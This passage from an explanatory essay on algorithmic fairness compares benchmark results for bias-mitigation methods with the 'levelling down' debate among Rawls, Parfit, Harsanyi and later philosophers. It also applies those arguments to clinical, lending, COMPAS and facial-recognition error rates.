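However, much of the gain came from giving the disadvantaged group more favourable labels. Its FPR rose along with its TPR, so the table does not show that the classifiers became better at distinguishing the group's positive cases from its negative ones. A false positive may benefit an applicant who wants a loan, but not if they then default. Chen and colleagues did not report accuracy for each group, so we cannot tell how often the disadvantaged group's error fell.

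Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, got much worse results. When they penalised differences between the groups' predictions, across several healthcare databases and outcomes, several measures of performance declined within nearly every group. The difference between the two studies' results therefore depends on the method and on whether researchers measure the TPR alone or the quality of the predictions more broadly, as well as on whether the data are tables or images.

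Chen and colleagues also tested whether the privileged group's losses were necessary. They took the strongest of the eight methods, MirrorFair, and applied it only to the disadvantaged group, keeping the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with applying it to everyone, the privileged group's TPR was higher in 16 of 32 tasks and lower in one. The disadvantaged group's TPR was unchanged in 31 tasks, and overall accuracy was unchanged in 28. In many tasks, then, the privileged group's loss did not benefit the other group. The less harmful version nevertheless did worse on the gap measures, and its gap in approval rates was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in one. It also has drawbacks, since it gives out a slightly larger total number of favourable labels and requires knowing each person's group.

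### Smaller groups are harder to help

*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) tested four fairness methods on groups formed by combining several attributes. The models predicted whether a person was smiling in CelebA photos and how anxious a writer was from a set of written answers. Lower false positive rates (FPRs) are better in the results below.

| Method | CelebA, best group | CelebA, worst group | Anxiety, best group | Anxiety, worst group |
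|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8% | 36% | 27% | 50% |
| Adversarial training | 7% | 32% | 28% | 53% |
| FairGrad | 14% | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| INLP | 9% | 34% | 27% | 49% |
| Fair MixUp | 8% | 37% | 30% | 61% |

The worst-off group did better than under ordinary training in three of the eight comparisons and worse in five. Many of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs, and INLP's one-point gain on the anxiety data could easily be due to chance. Adversarial training on CelebA is the clearest success, since it helped both the best-served and the worst-served group. Zietlow and colleagues had found losses from adversarial training on CelebA, but they measured accuracy. Maheshwari and colleagues also trained only a small network on top of a fixed image model, which may have left more training error to redistribute.

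FairGrad's result on CelebA shows that a model can score better on a gap measure while doing worse for the groups being compared. FairGrad repeatedly adjusts each group's weight in training. Its FPR was higher than ordinary training's in both the best and the worst group, but it counted as fairer on the standard ratio-based measure because the ratio between the two groups' true-negative rates moved closer to one.

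The methods also helped less as the groups became smaller. When Maheshwari and colleagues defined groups on CelebA by a single attribute, every method did better on the worst-off group than ordinary training, the best by 26 points. When they used four attributes, only adversarial training did better, by 3 points. They attribute the decline to having fewer training examples per group.

### Results against a well-tuned baseline

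A fairness method can look good only because researchers compared it with a badly tuned model. To avoid this, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* tuned ordinary training as carefully as its 13 alternatives, using over 10,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. It covered seven image datasets: four of people or faces, two of skin lesions and one of birds. For each method, the researchers preferred a version that improved both groups and accepted losses for both only as a last resort. They then checked the chosen version on new data.

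The table shows how many datasets had each outcome on the new data. One method could not run on one of the datasets, so there are 90 results in total.

| Method | Both groups gained | Only the worse-off group gained | Both groups lost | Only the better-off group gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| LAFTR | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| MCDP | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
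| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| All 13 methods | 29 | 9 | 39 | 13 |

The worse-off group gained in 38 of the 90 results and lost in 52. The two methods that penalise gaps directly, GapReg and MCDP, helped it in 4 of 14 results. FSCL, which trains the model to represent images with the same label similarly regardless of the person's group, did better. LAFTR, a form of adversarial training, was less consistent. These counts include only the direction of each change, and many changes were under one percentage point. The selection procedure also favoured harmless versions, so a developer who selected only for a small gap could expect worse results.

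RandAugment applies random changes to the training images, such as rotations and colour shifts, which helps a model handle new images. It is not a fairness method. The next table compares it with GapReg on the five datasets of people for which all the figures are available. Each cell gives the worse-off group's score, followed by the gap between groups in points. The score is accuracy for the first three datasets and AUC for the two skin-lesion datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k. AUC measures how well a model ranks malignant cases above benign ones.

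| Dataset | Ordinary training | GapReg | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.8 / 6.8 | 83.2 / 5.9 | 83.9 / 6.8 |
| FairFace | 66.3 / 0.9 | 64.1 / 1.9 | 67.7 / 1.4 |
| Facet | 64.3 / 4.3 | 62.2 / 6.3 | 64.9 / 3.8 |
| HAM10000 | 84.7 / 4.1 | 82.6 / 3.1 | 84.7 / 5.0 |
| Fitz17k | 88.4 / 2.9 | 88.5 / 1.8 | 90.2 / 2.5 |

On HAM10000, GapReg narrowed the gap between younger and older patients by a point, but the worse-off group's score fell by two points. RandAugment widened the gap without lowering that group's score. On Fitz17k, where the groups are people with lighter and darker skin, GapReg slightly helped the worse-off group, but RandAugment helped it more while leaving a larger gap. RandAugment widened the gap on five of the seven datasets, so a developer who compared only gaps would usually have preferred ordinary training.

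A method can also narrow one gap while widening another. On CelebA, MCDP raised the demographic parity score from 67 to 93, where higher means more equal. The worse-off group's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.1%, and the accuracy gap grew from 6.8 to 7.5 points.

The benchmark also included models that match images with text, which can classify photographs without being trained for the task. Applying a correction called SFID to one of them, CLIP, narrowed the accuracy gap on CelebA from 16.0 to 13.7 points but lowered the worse-off group's accuracy from 67.4% to 66.4%. On UTKFace, another face dataset, it narrowed the gap from 1.9 to 1.6 points and raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 95.9% to 96.0%.

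Larger models can help the worse-off group without closing the gap. The researchers compared small and large versions of four families of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In every family, the largest version had higher average accuracy for the worse-off group than the smallest did. The gap was narrower in the largest versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama, but wider in the other two families. In LLaVA-1.6, for instance, the worse-off group's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 66.9% while the gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points.

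## Why should the worst-off group decide, and what do defenders of equality reply?

The largest LLaVA-1.6 model performs slightly better for the worse-off group than the smallest does, but the gap between the groups is wider. Whether that makes it fairer is a moral question, one that philosophers have argued about for decades in relation to incomes, health and education. Both sides of the dispute over classifiers borrow from their arguments.

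Part of the case against gap measures does not depend on special concern for the worst off. The clinic in the earlier example can choose model 1 (TPRs of 90% in group A and 80% in group B), model 2 (74% in both) or model 3 (97% and 82%). Model 3 is best for both groups, so even a clinic that cared only about how many sick patients it caught would choose it. The choice is harder when helping the worst-off group makes another group worse off. Supporters of minimax fairness need an argument for these cases, and they often turn to John Rawls.

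### Rawls's difference principle

Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) for the difference principle, which requires a society to arrange its social and economic inequalities to most benefit its least advantaged members. He imagined people agreeing on the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or interests. He assumed that they want to do well themselves and don't mind if others do better. Any of them might turn out to be among the worst off, so Rawls expected them to choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible.

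Rawls later defended the principle by appealing to reciprocity, the idea that everyone should gain from a shared arrangement. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls measured these gains from an equal division of income and wealth. If they were measured from an existing unjust society, some people's gains would reflect bargaining power they got from past injustice. By analogy, if a clinic started from model 2's equal TPRs and moved to model 3, both groups would gain from the inequality.

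*A Theory of Justice* is less clear about inequalities that neither help nor harm the worst off. Suppose the clinic's only options are TPRs of 82% in both groups, or 97% in A and 82% in B. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) found three incompatible answers to this kind of choice in Rawls's book. In one passage, Rawls wrote that equality is preferable unless both people gain, which is also how a gap measure ranks the options. His diagram shows them as equally good, as they are under the plain minimax rule. Elsewhere he called his principle compatible with efficiency, which favours the unequal option, as the lexicographic rule does. Parfit thought this last answer was Rawls's true view. People behind the veil would want the extra 15 points in case they belonged to group A.

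### Does the principle apply to a classifier?

Rawls meant the difference principle for a society's "basic structure", its main political and economic institutions, and for goods such as income and wealth. One clinic's software is at most a small part of that structure, and a TPR is not a good that anyone owns. A correct diagnosis or a loan matters because of what it lets a person do. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, notes that egalitarians disagree about what people should have equal amounts of, such as welfare or resources. The paper also notes that researchers usually assume a classifier's labels help or hinder people in getting something valuable.

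Parfit notes that Rawls compared representative members of groups, not individuals. Minimax fairness resembles Rawls's principle in this respect because it compares group averages. But Rawls's groups were social classes, whose members have similar prospects in life, whereas a group defined by sex or race contains both rich and poor people.

Rawls also ranked other principles above the difference principle. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, stress that fair equality of opportunity is one of them. On their reading, Rawls would first discard every option that shows signs of unfair opportunity, then choose the remaining option that is best for the worst off. Detecting unfair opportunity may require comparing groups, so a follower of Rawls can't dismiss gaps between them as irrelevant.

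The worst-off group can also differ between the two standards. For Rawls, the least advantaged are the people with the poorest prospects in life, while in minimax fairness the worst-off group is the one with the highest error under one classifier. If the clinic's model misses more sick patients in a rich district than in a poor one, the minimax rule favours the rich district, even at the poor district's expense.

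This has some defence in medicine. Parfit considers the view that the most urgent needs should come first, even when the people who have them are better off overall. A rich patient with an undetected tumour, for example, has an urgent need. But this defence rests on urgency rather than on Rawls's theory, and it is weaker for loans or jobs. Rawls's theory therefore offers an analogy for minimax fairness but doesn't establish it.

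### Parfit's levelling-down objection

Parfit distinguishes two reasons for wanting people to be equally well off. "Telic" egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself. "Deontic" egalitarians object to it for some other moral reason, usually because it involves people acting unjustly.

Telic egalitarians, who hold that inequality is bad in itself, face the levelling-down objection. If they are right, removing inequality must be an improvement in at least one way, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would remove the inequality between sighted and blind people without helping anybody. A telic egalitarian must say that the result is better in one way, and Parfit observes that many people find this absurd.

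Defenders of equality usually reply that equality is only one value among several. The philosopher Larry Temkin, for example, accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he still thinks it would be wrong to blind anyone. Parfit (2012) answers that this doesn't avoid the objection, because a moral theory can give the right overall verdict and still be implausible about which facts count in an outcome's favour. In the clinic example, the objection is that the zero gap gives no reason to prefer model 2 to model 3, not even one outweighed by the extra missed patients.

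How much weight an egalitarian puts on equality also matters. Parfit calls egalitarians "moderate" if they never judge an outcome worse overall when its extra inequality harms nobody, and "strong" if they sometimes do. We can see the difference by scoring each of the clinic's models, assuming that the two groups have equal numbers of sick patients:

score = average TPR − w × gap

= (½ − w) × higher TPR + (½ + w) × lower TPR

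The weight w sets how much the gap counts. If w is above ½, the higher TPR gets a negative weight, so a gain for the better-off group alone lowers the score, which is strong egalitarianism. At exactly ½ only the lower TPR counts, as in the plain minimax rule. Below ½ both rates count, with more weight on the lower one. Model 3 scores highest when w is below 0.9, model 1 when w is between 0.9 and 1.1, and model 2 when w is above 1.1. A clinic that chooses model 2 must therefore value a one-point reduction in the gap more than a 1.1-point rise in the average TPR.

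Parfit thought the levelling-down objection had great force but did not settle the matter. One argument for the objection relies on the claim that nothing can be worse in any way unless it is worse for somebody. Anyone who thinks it bad when a murderer escapes punishment, even if the punishment would have helped nobody, rejects that claim.

Parfit's alternative was the "Priority View", which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. It supports many of the same policies as egalitarianism but for a different reason. In Parfit's analogy, people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe than people below, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived below. Likewise, a sick patient's need for a correct diagnosis does not depend on how well the clinic diagnoses others. The Priority View avoids the levelling-down objection because it considers only how well off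 each person is in absolute terms, so making some people worse off without helping anyone is not an improvement in any way.

### Equal error rates as a duty

The philosopher Sune Holm applied this debate to classifiers in 2023. Holm identified the usual complaint against equal error rates as a form of the levelling-down objection, and replied that the demand for equal rates is better understood as a revised form of deontic egalitarianism.

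On Parfit's account, deontic egalitarianism can survive the levelling-down objection because its defenders do not think inequality is bad in itself. They therefore need not see anything good in removing it by levelling down. They can hold that a worse-off group has a claim to be raised to the other group's level, but no claim to have the other group lowered. However, this version no longer supports ranking classifiers by their gaps. Under it, the clinic has a reason to improve model 3 for group B, but no reason to replace it with model 2.

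On the deontic version, the cause of a gap also matters. Parfit imagines that we are about to share something out equally when a gust of wind scatters it unevenly. If we wanted equal shares only to avoid favouritism, there is nothing to correct, because nobody favoured anyone. The same is true if a model does worse on one group because a disease is harder to see on that group's X-rays. But a hospital that collected few X-rays from that group may have shown favouritism, even if its model has the same gap.

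Holm had earlier defended equal performance with a principle of fairness from the philosopher John Broome. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that Broome's principle is about each individual's chance of receiving a good, such as an accurate prediction, and that equal group rates do not equalise those chances. Suppose both groups have a TPR of 80%, but every sick patient in group A has an 80% chance of a correct diagnosis, while half of those in group B have a 100% chance and half have a 60% chance.

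### Thomsen's alternative: harm

If unequal rates are not themselves the problem, the problem may be harm. In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen argues that indirect discrimination is bad when and because it harms people. A classifier discriminates indirectly when it doesn't use group membership itself but relies on information that correlates with it, as height does with sex, and so puts one group at a disadvantage.

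Thomsen imagines a hospital that uses software to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. Untreated malignant tumours are fatal, but the treatment has very bad side effects. Suppose the software is 99% accurate for one group and 95% for another, and nobody can raise the 95%. The hospital could equalise accuracy only by misdiagnosing more people in the first group. Thomsen sees no reason at all to do that, and concludes that unequal accuracy can't be what makes discrimination bad.

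Thomsen makes a similar argument about equal shares of positive labels. If half of one group's tumours are malignant and a fifth of the other's, perfectly accurate software labels very different shares of their tumours malignant, and the hospital could equalise the shares only by misdiagnosing people. In a third case, missed tumours kill members of one group but not the other, so equalising the balance between missed tumours and false alarms may mean replacing false alarms with deaths.

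On the harm-based account, the same 95% accuracy can be discriminatory or not, depending on the alternatives. If developers could raise it without making the other group worse off, failing to do so harms the people whom the software misdiagnoses. If they could not raise it, the software does not harm them in this way. Thomsen allows that limited training data may make a group's lower accuracy unavoidable. But whether an error is avoidable depends on what we treat as fixed. Errors that a developer can't avoid with this year's data may result from the hospital's decision, years earlier, not to collect more.

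A university with exactly 100 places is a harder case for the account. Retraining its classifier changes who is refused but not how many, so no version seems to cause more harm than another. Thomsen replies that a refusal harms some people more than others. Members of groups with a history of discrimination often have less money or fewer other options, so shifting refusals onto them increases the total harm.

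Unequal treatment can also harm people other than those a classifier gets wrong. Thomsen imagines a hospital that uses software to diagnose the majority and flips a coin for the minority. If this became known, members of the minority would reasonably feel humiliated, and other people might take it as support for their prejudices. On Thomsen's account, these harms can justify some levelling down to narrow a gap, until the harm from lost accuracy is greater. But in the clinic, model 2 misses so many more sick patients than model 3 that the gap would have to cause a great deal of stigma to justify choosing model 2.

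### What defenders of equality reply

The levelling-down objection is less convincing in cases of favouritism. If a judge cancels parking fines for friends, ending the practice makes the friends poorer and gives other drivers nothing, but most people would call it an improvement. The judge wronged the other drivers by treating them as less important. Parfit calls this a matter of comparative justice, because whether the judge treats someone unjustly depends on how the judge treats others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* likewise separates comparative complaints about algorithms from non-comparative ones.

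A patient whose tumour the clinic misses may complain both that the clinic should have found it and that the clinic takes more care over other people's tumours. Replacing model 3 with model 2 might remove the second complaint, but more patients in both groups would have the first. So even if the comparative complaint is real, it justifies the replacement only if it outweighs a large increase in missed tumours. That complaint is also strongest when the gap between the groups comes from favouritism or neglect, which isn't always the case.

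A gap can still be evidence of neglect. In an example from Hertweck and colleagues, all students deserve a B, but their teacher gives a C to everyone in one small group. The marks differ little overall, and only comparing the groups' averages reveals the bias. In another example, six equally talented people, three from each of two groups, earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. The lowest wage is 10 euros whether the groups alternate along the pay scale or one group holds the three lowest-paid jobs. The second pattern suggests unequal opportunities, but a rule based only on the worst-off individual would miss it.

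Minimax fairness can distinguish the two patterns because it compares group averages, and the lowest average is 30 euros in the first pattern and 20 in the second. But the worst group's level alone doesn't show whether anyone has neglected that group. If the clinic knew only that group B's TPR was 82%, it might think that nobody could do better. Group A's 97% is evidence that a much better result may be possible, so the clinic has reason to check B's training data, equipment and labels.

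This is a strong argument for reporting gaps, but a weak one for closing them by any means. If neglect caused the gap, the remedy is to collect the missing data or redesign the model. Lowering A's TPR to match B's would hide the neglect without fixing it. A defender of equality could answer that a firm rule against large gaps pushes developers to collect the data or redesign the model, whereas developers who are free to use model 3 may never improve it for B. If the rule did lead to a better model, that would be a good reason to tolerate a worse one for a time.

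Competition weakens another assumption behind the levelling-down objection, that one group's gain takes nothing from the others. At Thomsen's university, a place given to one applicant can't go to another. Suppose each group has 60 qualified applicants for the 100 places. One model admits 57 of those in group A and 30 in group B, and another admits 48 and 42. The second is worse for A, but 12 more qualified people from B get in. The second model redistributes places rather than levelling down, and the minimax rule also favours it, because the lowest TPR rises from 50% to 70%.

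The minimax rule can fail to account for competition after the classifier's decisions. Suppose a bank lends to small businesses, and changes its model so that TPRs rise from 90% to 97% for owners in group A and from 80% to 82% for owners in group B. If the owners compete for the same customers, B's owners now face more rivals with bank finance, and some may be worse off despite their group's higher TPR. An advocate of a smaller gap can then argue that the first model was better for B. The argument doesn't apply to a diagnosis that one patient can receive without depriving another, but it would apply if the clinic had too few beds for the patients it diagnosed.

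Another concern is equal standing in public institutions. Parfit thought that the demand for equality is most plausible for legal and political status. Defendants can't choose another court the way rejected borrowers can try another bank. If a court's risk model wrongly flags low-risk defendants from one group three times as often as those from another, members of the first group bear more of the burden of keeping everyone safe. They may reasonably doubt that the court regards them as equal citizens, even if no available model would flag fewer of them.

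If the court equalised the rates by wrongly flagging more people from the other group, it would detain people who pose little risk, which is also a failure of respect. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down can itself cause stigma, damage solidarity and show unequal concern, so people who value equality of status have their own reasons to oppose it. Equal standing more clearly supports taking equal care in building a system, and sometimes refusing to use one at all, than deliberately adding errors.

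### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

The economist John Harsanyi objected that Rawls's principle gives the worst off too much priority. Economists call the rule behind it "maximin" because it maximises the minimum. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, began with maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Suppose you live in New York and can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly to Chicago and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst possible outcomes, so it requires you to stay in New York, however safe the flight and good the job.

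Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already separated this rule from maximin as a standard of fairness, and offered reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. But one of Harsanyi's examples is about fairness itself. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. With the drug, the first patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, and the second, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. The difference principle gives the drug to the second patient, who is worse off, although the first would gain much more. Harsanyi's deeper objection was that the principle lets the smallest interest of the worst-off person override the greatest interests of everyone else, however many they are.

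Rawls thought that sacrificing the worst off for a greater total benefit would treat them merely as a means to other people's ends. Harsanyi answered that denying people a resource they have no prior right to doesn't use them as a means. If it did, he argued, sacrificing one person's vital need for another's trivial one would be an even clearer case of using someone as a means.

A follower of Rawls could reply that the difference principle governs basic institutions, not a doctor's choice between two patients. That may defend Rawls, but it doesn't help minimax fairness, because a clinic's classifier is much more like the doctor's choice than like a constitution or a tax system. Anyone who applies maximin to classifiers drops the restriction that would exclude Harsanyi's example.

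Suppose the clinic could also choose model 4, with TPRs of 88% in group A and 83% in group B. The minimax rule favours model 4 over model 3, because its lowest TPR is 83%, compared with 82% for model 3. Of every 1,000 sick patients in each group, model 4 would catch 10 more in B and miss 90 more in A than model 3. The veil of ignorance doesn't clearly support this choice. Harsanyi thought that people behind it would maximise their expected benefit. A sick patient who was equally likely to belong to either group would have an 89.5% chance of a correct diagnosis under model 3 and 85.5% under model 4.

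Harsanyi conceded that in most everyday situations Rawls's theory and utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total benefit, would lead to much the same decisions. Similarly, how often minimax fairness makes extreme demands depends on the models available. If a small gain for the worst-off group leaves the others only slightly worse off, the objection hardly matters.

Another objection is that the worst-off group is not the same as the worst-off people. Group A's TPR of 97% under model 3 could be an average of 99% for nine-tenths of its sick patients and 79% for the rest. That last tenth does worse than group B's average of 82%, but the minimax rule gives them no weight because they belong to the better-served group. Group B's average could also combine a TPR of 92% for half of its sick patients with 72% for the other half, and any improvement might go entirely to the first half.

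Hertweck and colleagues make this objection to Martinez and colleagues' version of minimax fairness. They suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of individuals, both overall and within each group, though this requires a measure of how well off each person is. Smaller groups would also help but would not remove the problem, since any group with more than one member can hide differences between its members.

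### Priority weighting and floors

Parfit's Priority View lies between maximin and simply adding up everyone's benefits. It gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but a large enough benefit to others can outweigh those benefits. It does not specify how large the extra weight should be. Parfit describes the difference principle as an extreme version of this view, in which the weight is absolute.

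We can roughly apply the idea to the clinic by giving more weight to each sick patient caught in group B than to each one caught in group A. This assumes that people in B are worse off. If B is the richer group, the extra weight might belong to A, or to poor patients in both groups. Model 3 beats models 1 and 2 with any positive weights because it is better for both groups. It also beats model 4 unless a patient in B counts for more than nine times as much as one in A, since model 4 catches nine fewer sick patients in A for each additional one it catches in B.

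A floor instead sets a minimum that every group must reach. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", such as a lowest acceptable TPR, for cases where low rates harm people. Narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off doesn't meet such a constraint, because the group below the minimum still has to improve.

The moral case for floors is strongest where falling below some level is disastrous. Hertweck and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive and there are only forty units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Similarly, if doctors can't safely rely on a test with a TPR below 80%, raising one group's TPR from 78% to 80% matters more than raising another's from 95% to 97%.

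The table shows which model the clinic would choose under each rule, first among the original three and then with model 4 added. Both groups have the same number of sick patients.

| Rule | Choice among models 1–3 | Choice with model 4 added |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | 2 | 2 |
| Most sick patients caught | 3 | 3 |
| Minimax | 3 | 4 |
| Priority weighting, B's patients count double | 3 | 3 |
| Priority weighting, B's patients count ten times | 3 | 4 |
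| Floor of 80%, then most patients caught | 3 | 3 |
| Floor of 83%, then most patients caught | none qualifies | 4 |

A floor alone rarely settles the choice. Models 1 and 3 both meet the 80% floor. If the clinic then chose the model with the smaller gap, it would adopt model 1, even though model 3 is better for both groups. A floor also does not entirely avoid Harsanyi's objection. Raising the floor from 82% to 83% would rule out model 3 and require the same sacrifice from group A as the minimax rule. A clinic therefore needs a reason for the floor it sets, such as that a test does more harm than good below that rate.

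Defenders of equality can still object that a minimum standard does not account for differences between groups above it. Hertweck and colleagues leave this open. If all that matters is keeping harm small in every group, it is enough for each group to meet the minimum. But if a persistent difference above the minimum is a sign of structural injustice, the clinic should keep comparing groups even after both meet it.

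## Which measure decides who is worst off?

Before an institution can apply a floor or a minimax rule, it has to choose which error to count, and that choice can change which group is worst off. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants with later arrest records. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend ("flagged" below), and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

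| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among people with no new arrest (FPR) | 45% | 23% | Black |
| Not flagged, among people with a new arrest (false-negative rate) | 28% | 48% | White |
| All predictions that were wrong | 36% | 33% | Black |
| No new arrest, among people flagged | 37% | 41% | White |
| New arrest, among people not flagged | 35% | 29% | Black |

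The first two rows identify different worst-off groups because COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and only 35% of white ones. Flagging more of a group's members tends to raise its FPR and lower its false-negative rate. A minimax rule applied to the FPR would therefore prioritize lowering that rate for Black defendants, while one applied to the false-negative rate would prioritize lowering it for white defendants.

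The last two rows are less reliable than the others because the journalists made a mistake in building their dataset. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this mistake raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It has little effect on the FPR, the false-negative rate or overall accuracy.

Medical models can show the same split. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a model that reads chest X-rays. It wrongly classified female, Black and younger patients as healthy more often than other patients. Groups with higher rates of this error tended to have lower rates of the opposite error, finding disease in healthy patients.

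The names of the rates can be misleading because they depend on which label counts as positive. Yang and colleagues used the label "no finding", so "positive" meant healthy and a missed disease was a false positive, whereas it would be a false negative for a model whose positive label is "pneumonia". It is safer to say which mistake matters before choosing a rate.

### Choosing by harm

For a defendant, a false positive is the worse mistake because it can lead to wrongful detention. A false negative usually helps the defendant, and the harm falls on the victims of any later crime. The false-positive rate is therefore the better measure of which defendants fare worst under the score, and by that measure Black defendants do. White defendants' higher false-negative rate means that COMPAS more often rated white reoffenders as low risk than Black reoffenders.

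A court might still want to count both errors, for instance if crimes mostly harm people from the defendant's own community. It could then give each error a cost and add them up:

harm per member = cost of a false positive × (1 − base rate) × FPR + cost of a false negative × base rate × false-negative rate

If the two kinds of error are given equal weight, this is proportional to the share of predictions that are wrong. With ProPublica's counts, Black defendants are worse off if a false positive is given more than about 0.58 times the weight of a false negative, and white defendants are worse off if it is given less. So if a wrongful detention is at least as bad as a missed reoffence, Black defendants are the worst-off group.

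In diagnosis, the worse error is usually missing a disease. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* notes that a sick patient whom a model calls healthy gets no treatment when they most need it. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), drawing on work by Buijsman, agrees that false negatives may well be the worst error in diagnosis, but says this depends on the disease and on how doctors limit the harm of false alarms. In lending, it calls false positives the worst error, since a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it. A lender that looked only at the TPR would miss that harm.

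Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, argue that every such rate rests on hidden moral assumptions. Comparing the true positive rates of men and women who apply for loans assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone and that only people who would repay have a claim to one. They propose that institutions state openly how good or bad each outcome is for the person concerned and who has a claim to the benefit.

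Their example is an expensive new cancer drug that cures everyone who takes it but gives some patients serious side effects. Over the next year, a treated patient without side effects loses no healthy life, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years, and a patient with side effects loses 0.8. The hospital treats patients who have a better than even chance of avoiding side effects. Researchers included too few members of a minority group in the drug's trials, so these patients are less likely to avoid side effects and the hospital treats fewer of them.

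The minority is worst off when judged by treatment rates, but raising its rate to match the majority's would harm the additional patients treated, because they have less than an even chance of avoiding side effects. A patient with a 40% chance can expect to lose 0.48 years of healthy life with the drug (60% of 0.8) and 0.4 without it. If the hospital also withheld the drug from majority patients who would benefit, both groups would be worse off. A minimax rule applied to healthy life lost avoids this result.

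The same decision can also affect groups differently. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) lets the value of each outcome vary by group. For example, a wrongly refused loan may do more damage to applicants with no savings.

People on different sides of a decision may disagree about which error matters. The Home Office commissioned a test of the face-search system that British police use to search custody photographs for suspects. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives false-positive rates, in a limited set of circumstances, of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer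 potential suspects. The police were worried about missing suspects, but false positives harm the people whom the system wrongly suggests.

### Why a single rate needs a cap

Minimising only the more harmful error is not enough, because a court could bring every group's FPR to zero by flagging nobody. Diana and colleagues instead minimise overall error under a cap on the FPR. On the Broward County arrest records, overall error was 39% with a cap of 5% and 44% with a cap of zero. They present the 5% cap as a reasonable middle point, since it reduces accuracy much less than a cap of zero does.

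But overall error makes the 5% cap look less harmful than it is. About 45% of the defendants in ProPublica's sample reoffended, so a rule that flags nobody has an error of about 45%. A model with 44% error therefore probably flags almost nobody, and the model with the 5% cap is only 5 points better. At that reoffending rate, and with no group's FPR above 5%, an overall error of 39% means that the model misses more than 80% of reoffenders. A court might accept that to avoid detaining people wrongly, but it should see the false-negative rate before deciding.

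The court could also cap both rates, but there may be no classifier that meets both caps. It could instead avoid trivial solutions by minimising the cost-weighted harm. It would then flag nobody only if wrongful detentions were so harmful, or the score so poor, that using the score did more harm than good.

### Penalising both errors at once

*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* tries to improve both rates during training. As described earlier, it finds the group most at risk of missed diagnoses and the group most at risk of false alarms in each batch of images. It then adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

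1. The first compares the lowest-scoring sick patients in the group at risk of missed diagnoses with the highest-scoring healthy patients from any group. It is large when the healthy patients score higher.
2. The second compares the highest-scoring healthy patients in the group at risk of false alarms with the lowest-scoring sick patients from any group.

A model can't satisfy these penalties by calling everyone sick or everyone healthy, because both require it to score sick patients above healthy ones.

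Kurian and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on 3,300 retinal maps labelled for glaucoma and 82,282 chest X-rays labelled for three conditions, with groups defined by age, race and sex. The disparity score below combines the ratio between the lowest and highest group TPR with the same ratio for FPR. It is zero when all groups have equal rates. Group DRO, which minimises the highest group loss, is included for comparison.

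| Method | Retina, disparity | Retina, AUC | X-ray, disparity | X-ray, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.354 | 0.845 | 0.254 | 0.749 |
| Group DRO | 0.323 | 0.834 | 0.163 | 0.741 |
| Both penalties | 0.226 | 0.839 | 0.127 | 0.742 |

On the retinal maps, using both penalties gave a lower disparity than using the TPR penalty alone (0.255) or the FPR penalty alone (0.248). On each dataset, the method had the lowest overall disparity of the seven compared, and it lowered AUC only slightly.

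However, the disparity score measures a gap, which levelling down can also narrow, so the results don't show whether the worst-off groups gained. To judge the method by its own aim, we would need the lowest TPR and the highest FPR before and after training.

### Rates and counts when places are limited

A hospital with a fixed number of specialist appointments can see one patient only by not seeing another. It has to choose whether to compare groups by the share of each group's sick patients it finds, which is the true positive rate (TPR), or by the number it finds per member of the group, which is the base rate times the TPR. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) uses the second measure.

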